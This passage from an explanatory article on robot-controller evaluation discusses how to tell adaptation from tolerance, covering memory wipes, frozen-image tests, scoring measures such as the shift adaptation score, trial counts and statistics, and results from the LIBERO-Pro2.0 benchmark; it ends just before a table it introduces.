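Wiping memory can also understate adaptation, because evidence about the current condition may remain outside the controller. Suppose a motor rule with no memory sends −1 at x = 1 and +2 at x = 2. Starting from 1, a normal motor reaches zero at once. A reversed motor goes to 2, and the next command brings it to zero. The rule works with both kinds of wiring because only a reversed motor ever reaches 2, so the position shows how the motor is wired. A wiping test would miss this because the rule has no memory to erase.

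### Withholding new observations

A controller can't adapt to a change if it receives no evidence of it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compares runs in which a policy receives live camera images after a change with runs in which it keeps receiving the last image from before it. A frozen image hurts most robots even when nothing changes, so the benchmark repeats both kinds of run without the change. It then calculates

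G = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen),

where S₁ is the success rate with the change and S₀ the rate without it.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of live runs and 50% of frozen runs without the change, and in 30% and 5% with it. Then G = (30 − 5) − (95 − 50) = −20 points. New images still help after the change, but by less than they do without it. A policy that mostly fails after the change has little room for a positive G, so a negative G doesn't mean that the policy ignores new images. The average G was negative for all five policies in the benchmark's test.

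A positive value doesn't prove adaptation either. Suppose the motor's strength rises from 1 to 1.5 just after the rule u = −x has read x = 1. If the reading then freezes, the rule keeps sending −1, and after ten steps x is 14 from the target, compared with 9 without the change. With live readings, the error is almost zero either way. Live readings therefore reduce the error more under the change, even though the rule never adapts.

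Many robot policies choose their actions in batches, and the resulting delay can hide adaptation. In the *LIBERO-MAX* tests, Zhang and colleagues found that after a change, Cosmos-Policy typically carried out seven more actions from the old batch before it received a new image. Live and frozen runs are identical until that image arrives, and by then the robot may have knocked the object over.

Withholding observations is most useful for ruling out adaptation. If a policy succeeds just as often with frozen images, it isn't using the cameras to adapt, although it may still be using the robot's joint sensors.

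### Reading the condition from a network

Researchers sometimes train a second network, called a probe, to predict the condition from the controller's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the controller may not be using it. For example, a motor controller could store its recent positions and commands and still send u = −x. A probe could learn to calculate b from the stored numbers, even though the controller doesn't use b to choose its commands.

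To test whether a controller uses the information, experimenters have to change it and watch the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that a simple linear formula recovered the key's position from the summary, which is evidence that the information was there, and that the transplants changed where the agent went, which is evidence that the agent used it.

### OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI applied several of these tests to a controller for a human-like robot hand. Existing software worked out the moves, and the controller carried them out by turning the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. The controller had a recurrent memory, an internal state that it updated at every step. It trained only in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years.

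The training method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single environment based on measurements of the real hand, so the range for each property, such as the size of the cube, begins as a single value. The method repeatedly sets one property to an end of its range while the others vary, and records how many goals the controller achieves. The range grows at that end if the average is above an upper threshold, and shrinks if it is below a lower one. The researchers expected that a network facing more environments than it could memorise would have to learn to identify the one it was in.

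To test for adaptation, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. Without interference, flips settled at about 4 seconds each, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than the first flip. The averages included only trials that reached 50 flips, so they couldn't fall just because harder trials dropped out partway. This also excluded the hardest environments from the timings, and the researchers reported failure rates separately.

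They then interfered after the tenth and thirtieth flips, in three different ways:

- **Wiping the memory.** Flips became slower and then sped up again, although the physics had not changed. The slowdown was smaller than at the start of a trial, and failures stayed close to zero. The researchers put this down to the cube already being in a good position, which is another case of the world holding on to useful information.
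- **Redrawing the physical conditions.** Flips again slowed and recovered, but the hand failed more often than after a memory wipe. The researchers suggest that it was still acting in ways that suited the old conditions. Selection may also have contributed, because trials that survive ten flips tend to have easy conditions, and a new draw is on average harder.
- **Disabling a random joint.** Failures jumped and then gradually declined. Performance never quite caught up with trials in which the joint was disabled from the start. The memory may have become hard to revise, or those other trials may have kept the advantage of at least ten extra flips with the disabled joint.

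The memory wipe is the strongest evidence of adaptation, because only the memory changed. But the memory might also store information about a finger movement in progress, and losing that would slow the next flip too. Transplanting the memory from a trial with a different cube could have helped separate the two explanations, but the researchers report no such test.

The researchers also used probes to predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Accuracy was at chance at the start of a trial but soon rose above 80%. For the cube's mass, it stayed at 50% to 60%. They suggest that mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly and deliberately. A controller that tossed a plain block around to reorient it stored more information about the block's mass.

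The researchers tested the real hand with disturbances that had not been part of training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still managed several flips and face rotations under each condition. The researchers didn't measure how much performance suffered or compare the controller with a fixed policy, so these demonstrations could reflect tolerance alone.

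### LocoFormer and memory that survives a fall

Walking is a convenient setting for such tests because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a speed or direction command can fully specify the goal. The controller only has to work out how its body and the ground respond. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one controller on a huge variety of computer-generated robots with two legs, four legs or wheels. The controller can draw on up to about 18 seconds of experience, and it keeps its memory after a fall. Training rewarded performance across several attempts, so the controller could use what it learned in a failed attempt to do better in later ones.

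The researchers tested the controller in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that it was not trained on. The score is the distance covered towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Controller | Average over ten robots | TRON1, a biped without ankles |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, five seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Short memory, but told the body's shape | 0.78 | 0.07 |
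| Separate expert trained for each robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Practice hardly changed the average, which was already high, but it helped a lot on the unstable TRON1. The short-memory controller can still adapt quickly to some extent using its 64 steps of history, so it is not a fixed policy. Its results show that knowing the body's shape does not make up for lacking a longer record of how the body moves.

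Liu and colleagues also doubled the ranges of the physical properties used in training and varied the practice time, with 50,000 episodes for each setting. All four types of robot stayed upright longer with more practice. Hard cases don't drop out of this test, because a robot that falls tries again with its memory intact. If the final attempt starts afresh, as it did in training, practice can help only through memory, so comparing some practice with none shows much of what a wiping test would. The researchers report no swapping test.

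The tests on real robots used changes that the controller had not trained on. With one knee locked, a four-legged robot tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two to three seconds. With its lower legs cut off, the robot stepped in place for seven to eight seconds before it began to swing its thighs widely and move forward, though a caption in the paper gives the time as "tens of seconds". A biped without ankles fell on its first attempt and walked on its third.

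In the most convincing of these demonstrations, a wheeled robot switched from rolling to walking when the researchers locked its wheels, and went back to rolling when they unlocked them. A robot that had only become more cautious over time would probably not have switched back.

Skild AI, which developed LocoFormer, says that a robot run by a specialist controller trained only for that robot flipped over when its lower legs were cut off. This suggests that narrow training can fail badly on an altered body. A fixed policy trained on many bodies would have been a fairer comparison with LocoFormer.

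*RopeFormer* (2026) applies long memory to robot arms, keeping a record of earlier attempts as they rotate and whip ropes with unknown properties. In simulation, this record improved later attempts in all three tasks, though the amount depended on the rope and the available observations. The same controllers also improved over repeated attempts with unfamiliar ropes on a real humanoid robot. In *RoboTTT* (2026), a robot whose policy draws on 8,000 steps of history succeeded in 6 of 10 trials after seeing one video of a person performing the task, while the comparison methods failed every time. This is adaptation to an instruction, and it doesn't establish that the policy would cope with a weakened motor.

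### If the controller succeeds, does it matter how?

A factory manager could reasonably care only about the success rate if the robot will always work within the tested conditions and the tests included enough trials. A tolerant controller may even be preferable, because it performs as well on the first attempt as on the hundredth. A biped that has to fall before it adapts would be unsuitable for places where a fall is dangerous, such as the top of a staircase.

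The distinction matters for predicting performance beyond the tests. Both motor controllers succeed at every constant b in the training range, 0.5 to 1.5, but the fixed rule fails with a stronger or reversed motor. The estimating controller handles both, but it can fail even within the training range if b changes from one step to the next. If b alternates between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step, starting with 0.5, the fixed rule halves the error each time and ends 0.001 from the target. The estimating controller always corrects for the previous step's motor strength and ends 3.2 away.

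Controllers that score about the same on familiar conditions can perform very differently on new ones, as OpenAI's robot hand shows. Akkaya and colleagues trained two controllers to reorient a block, one with hand-chosen ranges of conditions and one with automatic domain randomisation. Both had memory and trained for almost 14 days. The first averaged 42.5 successes out of a possible 50 in simulation, and the second averaged 40.5. On the real hand, over ten trials each, the first averaged 2.7 and the second 13.3. Better adaptation may explain the gap, since probes predicted the block's size more accurately from the memories of controllers trained on wider ranges. But wider training can also make a controller more tolerant, and this comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

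Adaptation can fail when a run lasts longer than those used in training. In a maze game, Wang and colleagues compared their agent with one that remembered its whole history. Both had trained on 500-step runs, and they found no meaningful difference between the two over that length. By the end of a 4,000-step run in the same maze, their agent was reaching 26.6 goals per 500 steps and the other only 0.8.

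Knowing whether a controller adapts to changes or merely tolerates them helps an evaluator choose the next stages. A tolerant controller mainly needs tests with larger changes, to find where its fixed rule fails. An adaptive controller also needs tests with rapid changes, with little time to gather evidence, and with runs much longer than those in training.

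## How are the results scored, and how many trials are needed?

The evaluation gives a success rate for each stage, static and runtime. Most readers want fewer numbers, but every way of condensing them loses information. The table shows invented success rates, in percent, for two delivery robots.

| Stage | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 95 | 100 |
| New conditions inside the training range | 90 | 100 |
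| Heavier load | 85 | 90 |
| Slippery floor | 20 | 60 |
| Load changes during the episode | 60 | 0 |
| **Average** | 70 | 70 |
| **Worst stage** | 20 | 0 |
| **Geometric mean** | 61 | 0 |

The averages are equal, but A is a poor choice for a wet warehouse, and B is useless wherever people add parcels along the way. The average also depends on how many stages of each kind the evaluator included. With a second runtime stage and the same results, A would average 68 and B would average 58.

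Scoring a controller by its worst stage exposes a failure like B's but leaves out the results from every other stage. A controller that succeeded 20% of the time at every stage would tie with A. The geometric mean, which Packer and colleagues used for extrapolation, includes every stage, but B's single failed stage reduces it to zero. It is also unstable when the success rate at any stage is near zero. If B had succeeded once in 20 trials at the last stage, its geometric mean would have been 49.

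When the stages differ only in the size of one change, the evaluator can plot performance against that size. The area under the curve, divided by the width of the tested range, is an average over that range, so it depends on where the range starts and ends. Suppose a motor trial succeeds if the final error is at most 1% of the starting error. The rule u = −x then succeeds for b between 0.37 and 1.63, and u = −0.77x succeeds for b between 0.48 and 2.12. The area for u = −x is 0.63 for both weakened motors (b from 0 to 1) and strengthened motors (b from 1 to 2). The area for u = −0.77x is 0.52 for weakened motors and 1.00 for strengthened ones, so u = −x scores higher on the first range and lower on the second.

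The performance gap between the learned controller and a reference controller that is told the condition shows how much of a failure comes from not knowing the condition. Rapid Motor Adaptation did well by this measure, closing about 80% of the gap between the robust controller and the informed one. But the gap doesn't measure how well either controller performs, and it is zero if both always fail.

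Scores for relative loss can also make a controller with a lower return look more robust. Wibowo and colleagues calculated the percentage of its training return that each driving method lost in new weather. In Hard weather, DrQ lost 40% and SRM lost 51%, but SRM still had the higher return, 45 compared with DrQ's 23, because its training return was much higher.

A success rate counts near misses as failures. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend adding other measures and a description of how the robot failed. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) also scored the share of a task's milestones that the robot reached. The success rate also depends on the time limit. On a task of turning a mug the right way up, the team's policies did better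 on real robots than in simulation. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real runs, the success rate on real robots fell to a similarly low level.

### Scoring a change during a run

A runtime change calls for at least four numbers:

- The immediate loss is the drop from the last measurement before the change to the first one after it.
- The lowest point is the worst performance after the change.
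- The recovery time runs from the change until performance is back at a stated level.
- The final level is the performance at the end of the observation period.

These numbers depend on how the evaluator smooths the data. Wibowo and colleagues measured success over the latest 50 episodes, so a single episode could move the rate by at most 2 percentage points. The largest immediate loss they report, for the algorithm DQN, is that maximum of 2 points, which means all five runs failed the first episode after the change.

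Smoothing also lengthens the measured recovery time. Suppose a controller has been succeeding every time, fails the first ten episodes after a change, and then never fails again. Its success rate over the last 50 episodes returns to 90% only at episode 55 after the change, when half of the failures have dropped out of the average.

If the controller is still learning, the evaluator also needs comparison runs in which nothing changes. PPO was still improving when its view was displaced. Its success rate rose slightly afterward, which on its own would look like perfect robustness, but it did better in runs without the displacement.

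### The shift adaptation score

Wibowo and colleagues combine several of these measures into one number between 0 and 1. Let M₀ be the average performance before the change and M₁ the average after it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A combined level F adjusts M₁ towards M₀:

F = M₁ − [(1 − M₁)/(2 − M₁)] × (M₁ − M₀).

Let E be the final level, G the gain from the lowest point to the final level, T the recovery time, and H the length of the period observed after the change. The shift adaptation score is

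SAS = √(F × E) / [1 + (T/H) × (1 − G) × (1 − E)].

T is zero if performance never falls below M₀ or never falls below the recovery target. If the controller needs to recover but doesn't reach the target in time, T equals H. The score excludes the immediate loss.

For DQN with moving obstacles, F was 0.844, E was 0.912, G was 0.252, and T was 91 of 150 episodes. The numerator is √(0.844 × 0.912) = 0.877, and the denominator is 1 + 0.607 × 0.748 × 0.088 = 1.040, so the score is about 0.84. The reported mean is slightly different, 0.837, because the researchers scored each of the five runs and then averaged the scores.

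The simulated grid measured 30 by 30 cells, with ten obstacles and one goal. The table gives the mean scores for a change to each of the five factors.

| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| View displaced by one cell | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Obstacles begin to move | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Agent starts on a different side | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Policy's outputs rounded off | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
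| New reward values | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

DQN ranks first when the obstacles move and last when the starting side changes. The algorithms' average scores over the five changes, 0.65, 0.62 and 0.60, hide these reversals almost completely. Some of the smaller differences, such as those in the rounding row, may be due to chance.

F also rises with a controller's performance before the change. If two controllers both average 0.5 afterwards, but one averaged 1.0 before and the other 0.5, the first scores 0.67 and the second 0.50, even though only the first got worse. The researchers wanted to distinguish consistently good performance from consistently poor performance, but this adjustment can affect a ranking. After the reward change, PPO had a higher average success rate than A2C (0.679 against 0.626) and a higher final level (0.620 against 0.608), but A2C got the higher score, partly because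 it had done better before the change.

A deeper fall can raise the score. Suppose a controller averages 0.5 before and after the change and ends at 0.5. If it never falls below 0.5, T is zero and it scores 0.50. If it dips briefly to 0.49 and never reaches the recovery target, T rises to H and it scores 0.33. If it falls to zero, with the same averages and final level, it scores 0.40 because G is larger.

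The recovery target is also a problem. The researchers set it at 0.90 for every algorithm, but A2C averaged only 0.81 before the change and PPO 0.73. To count as recovered after a dip, these two had to score well above their own earlier averages.

There is no general rule for weighing a slow recovery against a low final level. In a warehouse that handles glass, the lowest point might matter most. Wibowo and colleagues advise reporting the separate measures alongside the score, and a reader with a particular use in mind should rely mainly on the separate measures.

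### How uncertain is a success rate?

Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. The measured success rate is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 68% to 99%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. The result is therefore compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about one in a hundred to almost one in three.

The failure rate is also uncertain when every trial succeeds. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper 95% confidence limit on p of about 3/n. The limit is about 15% after 20 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

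*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) approximates the 95% interval as the measured rate plus or minus 1/√N, where N is the number of trials. The approximation is for rates between 25% and 75% and at least 36 trials. A staged test usually compares rates, and each rate adds its own error. With independent trials and rates near 50%, the margins are as follows.

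| Question | Margin of error | Trials per group for a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| How often does one controller succeed at one stage? | 1/√N | 100 |
| How much does it drop between two stages? | 1.4/√N | 200 |
| Does it drop more than another controller does? | 2/√N | 400 |

Anyone claiming greater robustness has to answer the last question. It involves four success rates, so with 50 trials for each, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of trials on a physical robot at 20 to 30.

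Large drops in success rate take far fewer trials to detect. Snyder and colleagues tested a robot on cleaning up a spill, first with a familiar towel and mug and then with a checkered towel and a taller mug. Success fell from 80% to 28%, and their statistical test needed 8 to 13 trials with each pair of objects to detect the difference.

In another test, a robot policy called Octo had to put a carrot on a plate. It succeeded in 68% of trials when unrelated objects were present a fifth of the time, and in 59% when they were present two fifths of the time. After 100 trials under each condition, the researchers could not tell whether the difference was real. They estimated that, if those were the true rates, they would need up to 500 trials per condition to tell reliably. If the number of trials is chosen so that the margin of error equals the expected drop, the test will miss a real drop of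 that size about half the time.

### Test episodes and training runs

Running more episodes with one trained controller reduces uncertainty about that controller, but not about the method that produced it, because another training run could produce a better or worse controller.

Suppose that controllers trained by the same method succeed 70% of the time on average, and that their true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An evaluator who runs one controller for 1,000 episodes can estimate that controller's success rate with a standard error of about 1.4 points, but the standard error for the method's average is about 10 points. Running ten separately trained controllers for 100 episodes each takes the same number of episodes and reduces the standard error for the method's average to about 3.5 points.

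Training ten large robot policies is often too expensive. The Toyota team ran 50 real or 200 simulated trials for most combinations of task, policy and condition, but it warns that its uncertainty intervals apply only to the particular policies it trained. A company can use the results directly to decide whether to install one of those policies, but a researcher needs more training runs to judge whether the training method is better.

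### Matched trials and blind operators

Evaluators can compare controllers on matched starting situations, as Zhao did when testing the walker with and without an expert. In simulation, the reused random seeds should include those that determine when a runtime change occurs. Suppose that in 100 matched trials A succeeds 70 times and B 60 times. If the matching is ignored, the 10-point gap is within the 14-point margin. But if B never succeeded where A failed, their outcomes differed in only ten trials, and A succeeded in all ten. If neither controller were better, a split that uneven would happen about 0.2% of the time.

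The Toyota team did something similar on physical robots, running every policy once, in random order, from each starting situation before moving to the next. The random order kept gradual changes, such as in daylight, from consistently favouring one policy. The operator arranged the objects by matching the camera's view to a transparent picture of the desired scene.

The operators didn't know which policy was running. If they had, a preference for one policy could have influenced how they placed the objects, when they ended an attempt, and how they filled in the score sheet. A different group checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs, and disagreed with the original judgement of success in 2.3% of cases and with 6.3% of answers to the more detailed questions. Errors of 2% hardly matter when success rates are near 50%, but they are too large for a test meant to show a failure rate below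 1%.

### Stopping early

Running 20 trials, looking at the result, and adding more if it is inconclusive increases the chance of a false finding with an ordinary statistical test. If two controllers are equally good and the evaluator checks at five evenly spaced points, using a 5% threshold each time, the chance of wrongly declaring a difference is about 14%. Snyder and colleagues confirmed in simulation that repeatedly applying a standard test raises the rate of false findings above 5%.

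Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe one that works like a series of bets that a new controller is better than an old one. The stake begins at X = 1, and after each pair of trials

X(new) = X(old) × [1 + ξ × (r₁ − r₀)],

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old controllers' scores between 0 and 1. The fraction ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet, and the evaluator has to fix it before seeing the next result. With ξ = 0.5, a pair in which only the new controller succeeds multiplies X by 1.5. A pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

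The evaluator stops and declares the new controller better if X reaches 20. If the new controller is not better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks. Eight wins without a loss are enough, since they bring X to 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6.

Scoring partial credit often reduces the number of trials needed to compare policies. In Toyota's data on five difficult tasks with real robots, a fixed plan used 500 trials. Stopping early reduced this to 376 with the best test for plain success and failure, and to 286 with partial credit. On one task, cutting an apple into slices, 50 trials per policy were too few to find a difference in success rates, but 29 were enough to find one in partial credit. A difference in partial credit doesn't establish a difference in success rates, though, because a policy that gets through more steps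 may not finish the job more often.

### Comparing many controllers

Five controllers make ten pairs. If the evaluator tests each pair at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is about 40% when all five are equally good. Repeating the comparisons at every stage raises that chance further. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among all the tests. This keeps the overall chance of a false finding at or below 5%, but each test then needs stronger evidence. The Toyota team applied the correction to the comparisons within each task but not across tasks, so a reader who scans many tasks for significant results should expect some false ones.

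Badithela and colleagues reduce the number of trials needed by reusing the error allowance. When their method settles one comparison, it reassigns that comparison's share of the allowance to those still undecided. It also directs new trials to controllers that are hard to tell apart. In a comparison of four robot policies, it needed about half as many trials as a sequential test with the Bonferroni correction.

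Even so, many rankings are less certain than they look. With 5,106 trials of seven policies from RoboArena, a benchmark that many laboratories run on real robots, the method could not separate the top five at a 10% error level; their average progress scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.46. The ranking methods that RoboArena's designers proposed always produce a complete order. One of them put the policy PG-Diff above π0 when it ranked four policies and below π0 when it ranked seven, although the data for those two were the same.

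All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, an assumption that controllers that adapt are especially likely to violate. If a robot keeps its memory from one trial to the next, the tenth trial depends on the first nine, and counting them as ten separate results overstates the evidence. The evaluator can reset the memory before every trial, as the SAIL-ON protocol did. If the test is meant to measure learning across attempts, the whole series of attempts should count as one trial.

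## How do current robot controllers perform when conditions change?

Current robot policies succeed much less often when conditions change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies on tabletop tasks. Their success rates fell by an average of 32 percentage points when conditions changed before an episode and 27 points when they changed during one. Twelve of the policies are vision-language-action models. Three are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will develop. The other two, Anchor-Align and RIPT-VLA, count as robustness-oriented.

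The benchmark sorts its 22 static shifts and 20 runtime changes into six groups.

| Group | Static shifts | Runtime changes |
|---|---|---|
| Task layout | 8, such as a target in a new place or a narrow route | 6, such as a receiver that moves or an obstacle that appears |
| Surroundings | 7, such as clutter or look-alike objects | 3, such as a camera that shifts or cuts out |
| Sensor input | 3, such as blurred images | 4, such as frozen or delayed frames |
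| Timing and commands | 1, a fixed delay or altered control rate | 3, such as lost commands |
| Robot | 2, such as a calibration error | 3, such as a dropped object |
| Language | 1, a reworded instruction | 1, an instruction restated midway |

The researchers tested each policy under these changes on the eight evaluation tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a basket or placing two moka pots on a stove. If a change looked invalid or ambiguous in the test videos, they either corrected and reran it or dropped it.

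### Rankings before and after the change

The table gives success rates in percent for eight of the policies.

| Policy | No change | Static shifts | Runtime changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3 | 55.9 | 61.6 |
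| π0 | 63.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 |

Success rates fell for all 17 policies, by 25.1 to 41.8 points under static shifts and 16.7 to 32.5 under runtime changes. The five best policies on ordinary tasks were within 1.4 points of each other on those tasks, but 15 points apart under static shifts. FastWAM dropped from second place to joint tenth, partly because it succeeded in only about 10% of episodes with degraded images, compared with 92% for π0.5. π0 fell the fewest points under static shifts, but only because its success rate was lower to begin with. It kept about 60% of that rate, while MolmoAct2 kept 73% of its own.

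The two policies designed for robustness did slightly worse than plain OpenVLA-OFT on both averages. Training on another benchmark's changes didn't help much either. OpenVLA-OFT+, which was trained on LIBERO-Plus data, solved 92.8% of LIBERO-Plus's camera variants but succeeded in only about 10% of episodes with *LIBERO-Pro2.0*'s static camera shift.

The camera on the robot's wrist may explain part of this. When something blocked the main view, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 66% of episodes with its wrist camera and 2% without it. Under the static camera shift, it succeeded in 15% with the wrist camera and 65% without it. The shift can apply to either camera, or to the alignment between them, so it probably often corrupted the wrist view. In LIBERO-Plus, by contrast, removing the wrist camera made camera changes much harder to handle.

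LingBot-VA ranks first under runtime changes because of two of the twenty changes, one in which an object blocks the receiver and one in which an obstacle appears on the robot's route. LingBot-VA succeeded in 97% and 93% of these episodes, while MolmoAct2 succeeded in 24% and 23%. Without these two changes, MolmoAct2 would lead by 83% to 80%. On one pair of tasks with a blocked receiver, LingBot-VA succeeded every time and the other 16 policies never did. This could reflect a real skill, or the test may have worked differently for LingBot-VA. The tests of combined changes, discussed below, make the second explanation more likely.

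### The same change before and during the episode

Seven changes have both a static and a runtime version. The success rates below, in percent, are averages over the four groups of tasks.

| Change | π0.5, static | π0.5, runtime | LingBot-VA, static | LingBot-VA, runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target moved | 73 | 50 | 60 | 53 |
| Receiver moved | 64 | 78 | 57 | 29 |
| Route obstructed | 18 | 22 | 89 | 93 |
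| View blocked | 77 | 93 | 93 | 97 |
| Camera moved | 0 | 16 | 6 | 61 |
| Robot's pose changed | 79 | 78 | 99 | 98 |
| Instruction reworded | 93 | 94 | 97 | 97 |

π0.5 performs better when the receiver is moved partway through the task than when it is moved beforehand, but LingBot-VA performs much worse. Runtime changes are therefore not consistently harder or easier than static ones.

Some of the gaps have simple explanations. A blocked view lasts the whole episode in the static version but only part of it in the runtime version. When the target moves during the robot's approach, the policy has to revise a movement it has already begun, which may be why both policies did worse in this case than when the target started somewhere new.

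As in LIBERO-Plus, policies may score well on reworded instructions only because they largely ignore the words. When the researchers replaced instructions with meaningless tokens, leading policies moved almost exactly as before. The policies still tried to grasp the target after the researchers removed it, and still reached for its usual place after the researchers moved it. The researchers caution that these examples don't prove memorisation.

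### What the frozen images show

In the frozen-image tests, the freeze began just before the change and lasted an eighth of the inference steps that the policy normally needs for the task. G is the benefit of live images when the change occurs minus their benefit when it does not.

OpenVLA-OFT shows how little room a policy that mostly fails has for a high G. When the target moved, the policy succeeded in 5.4% of episodes with live images and never with frozen ones, a benefit of 5.4 points. Without any change, it succeeded in 97.1% with live images and 45.6% with frozen ones, a benefit of 51.5 points. Therefore

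G = 5.4 − 51.5 = −46.1.

The success rate with frozen images can't be below zero, so −46.1 is the highest possible G for a policy that succeeds in 5.4% of live episodes. G could reach zero only if the policy succeeded in at least 51.5% of them. However, all of the policy's few successes after the change depended on new images, compared with about half of its successes without a change.

The measure is more useful when a policy often succeeds after the change. When an object dropped from the gripper, π0.5 succeeded in 65.3% of episodes with live images and 19.4% with frozen ones, a difference of 45.9 points. Without the drop, the rates were 93.3% and 88.1%, a difference of 5.2 points, so G = 45.9 − 5.2 = 40.7. The policy evidently used its cameras to find the object again. A fixed rule that always reaches for the object it sees could do the same, so this result doesn't show that π0.5 adapted.

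Live images can also lower a controller's success rate. When the camera moved, π0.5 succeeded in 38.8% of episodes with frozen images but only 16.3% with live ones, presumably because the frozen image still matched the view from training. With an obstacle on the route, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 50.0% of episodes with frozen images and 9.0% with live ones. The obstacle may have caused more failures by changing the images than by blocking the robot.

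Taking in new images more often did not reliably improve success. Across five runtime changes, average success was 21.6% when policies took in a new image after a full batch of actions, 24.1% after half a batch, and 19.2% after an eighth. FastWAM and Cosmos Policy did better with more frequent images, while Anchor-Align did better with more actions between images.

### Pausing, replaying and resetting

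The researchers also tried to help a policy recover from a runtime change by pausing the robot, replaying actions recorded in an undisturbed run, or returning the robot to the pose it had before the change. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over the 20 runtime changes.

| Policy | Carry on | Pause | Replay | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 64.6 | 48.9 | 23.8 | 33.0 |
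| π0.5 | 73.8 | 92.7 | 49.7 | 74.5 |
| Anchor-Align | 61.6 | 89.7 | 44.8 | 62.5 |
| FastWAM | 70.1 | 94.4 | 49.2 | 69.7 |
| Cosmos Policy | 72.2 | 98.2 | 49.2 | 74.7 |

Pausing seems very effective for four of the five policies, but the detailed results are suspicious. After a pause, π0.5 succeeded exactly 93.1% of the time under each of ten different changes, including a moved camera, lost commands and a restated instruction, compared with 93.3% when nothing changed. When the target moved, pausing raised success from about 50% to 93.8%, although waiting doesn't help a policy find an object in a new place. Most likely, the change in the paused runs had ended, or no longer had any effect, by the time the robot restarted. If so, these results support waiting out a temporary disturbance but provide little evidence about lasting changes.

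OpenVLA-OFT did worse after a pause, with a success rate of 48.9%. That is close to its success rate when the images froze briefly but conditions did not change, so it may simply be bad at resuming after an interruption.

Replay did badly on average, but its success depended heavily on the kind of change. Replayed actions don't adjust to changes, so π0.5 never succeeded with them when the target had moved or the object had dropped. For nine of the twenty changes, however, replay gave π0.5 a success rate of at least 95%, including for moved cameras, bad lighting and delayed images. A policy can apparently pass these nine largely by acting as if nothing had changed, so they test tolerance more than adaptation.

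On average, resetting worsened OpenVLA-OFT's performance and made little difference to the other controllers. It raised π0.5's success rate from 78.3% to 96.3% when the change had displaced the robot's joints, but in that case the reset directly undoes the change.

### Can training on changes fix the problem?

The researchers trained π0.5 further on 800 demonstrations recorded under five kinds of changed conditions, each in a static and a runtime version. They added 800 ordinary demonstrations to preserve the policy's existing skills.

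| Change | π0.5 before | π0.5 after |
|---|---|---|
| Target moved | 61.9 | 68.8 |
| Receiver moved | 71.0 | 73.2 |
| Route obstructed | 19.8 | 96.3 |
| Camera moved | 8.1 | 20.8 |
| Robot's pose changed | 78.7 | 91.7 |
| **Average** | 47.9 | 70.1 |

Most of the 22-point improvement comes from obstructed routes. Without them, the average gain is about 9 points. The policy failed in almost four out of five episodes with moved cameras, even after training with them.

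Only the changed versions of the eight test tasks were held out from this training, although the researchers describe the tasks themselves as held out. The ordinary demonstrations covered all 40 original tasks, including those eight. The controller had therefore trained on both the tasks and the kinds of change, and the test measures whether it can handle new pairings of them. The researchers also didn't train a version on ordinary demonstrations alone, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the changed ones. For obstructed routes, the gain is so large that the changed demonstrations almost certainly contributed.

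### Do separate successes add up?

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* concludes that a policy can cope with several changes one at a time and still fail when they occur together. Its main evidence is the near-total failure when a change to how an object fits its container is combined with another change. π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of episodes with the change of fit alone and 92.5% with a new object colour or texture alone, but in only 12.5% with both. The success rate with both would have been about 65% if the failures were independent and 62.5% if they never overlapped.

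A success rate of one in eight could mean that only one of the eight tasks remained solvable. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not report separate scores for each task, which could settle the question, but Cosmos Policy's result suggests that at least two were solvable. The published percentages are consistent with 240 episodes per combination, or 30 per task. If so, Cosmos Policy's 12.9% represents 31 successes, and a single task could account for at most 30.

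There is better evidence that the tests were flawed. The table compares three changes made one at a time with the same changes made in combinations. The first two results columns give the range across the five policies tested on the combinations.

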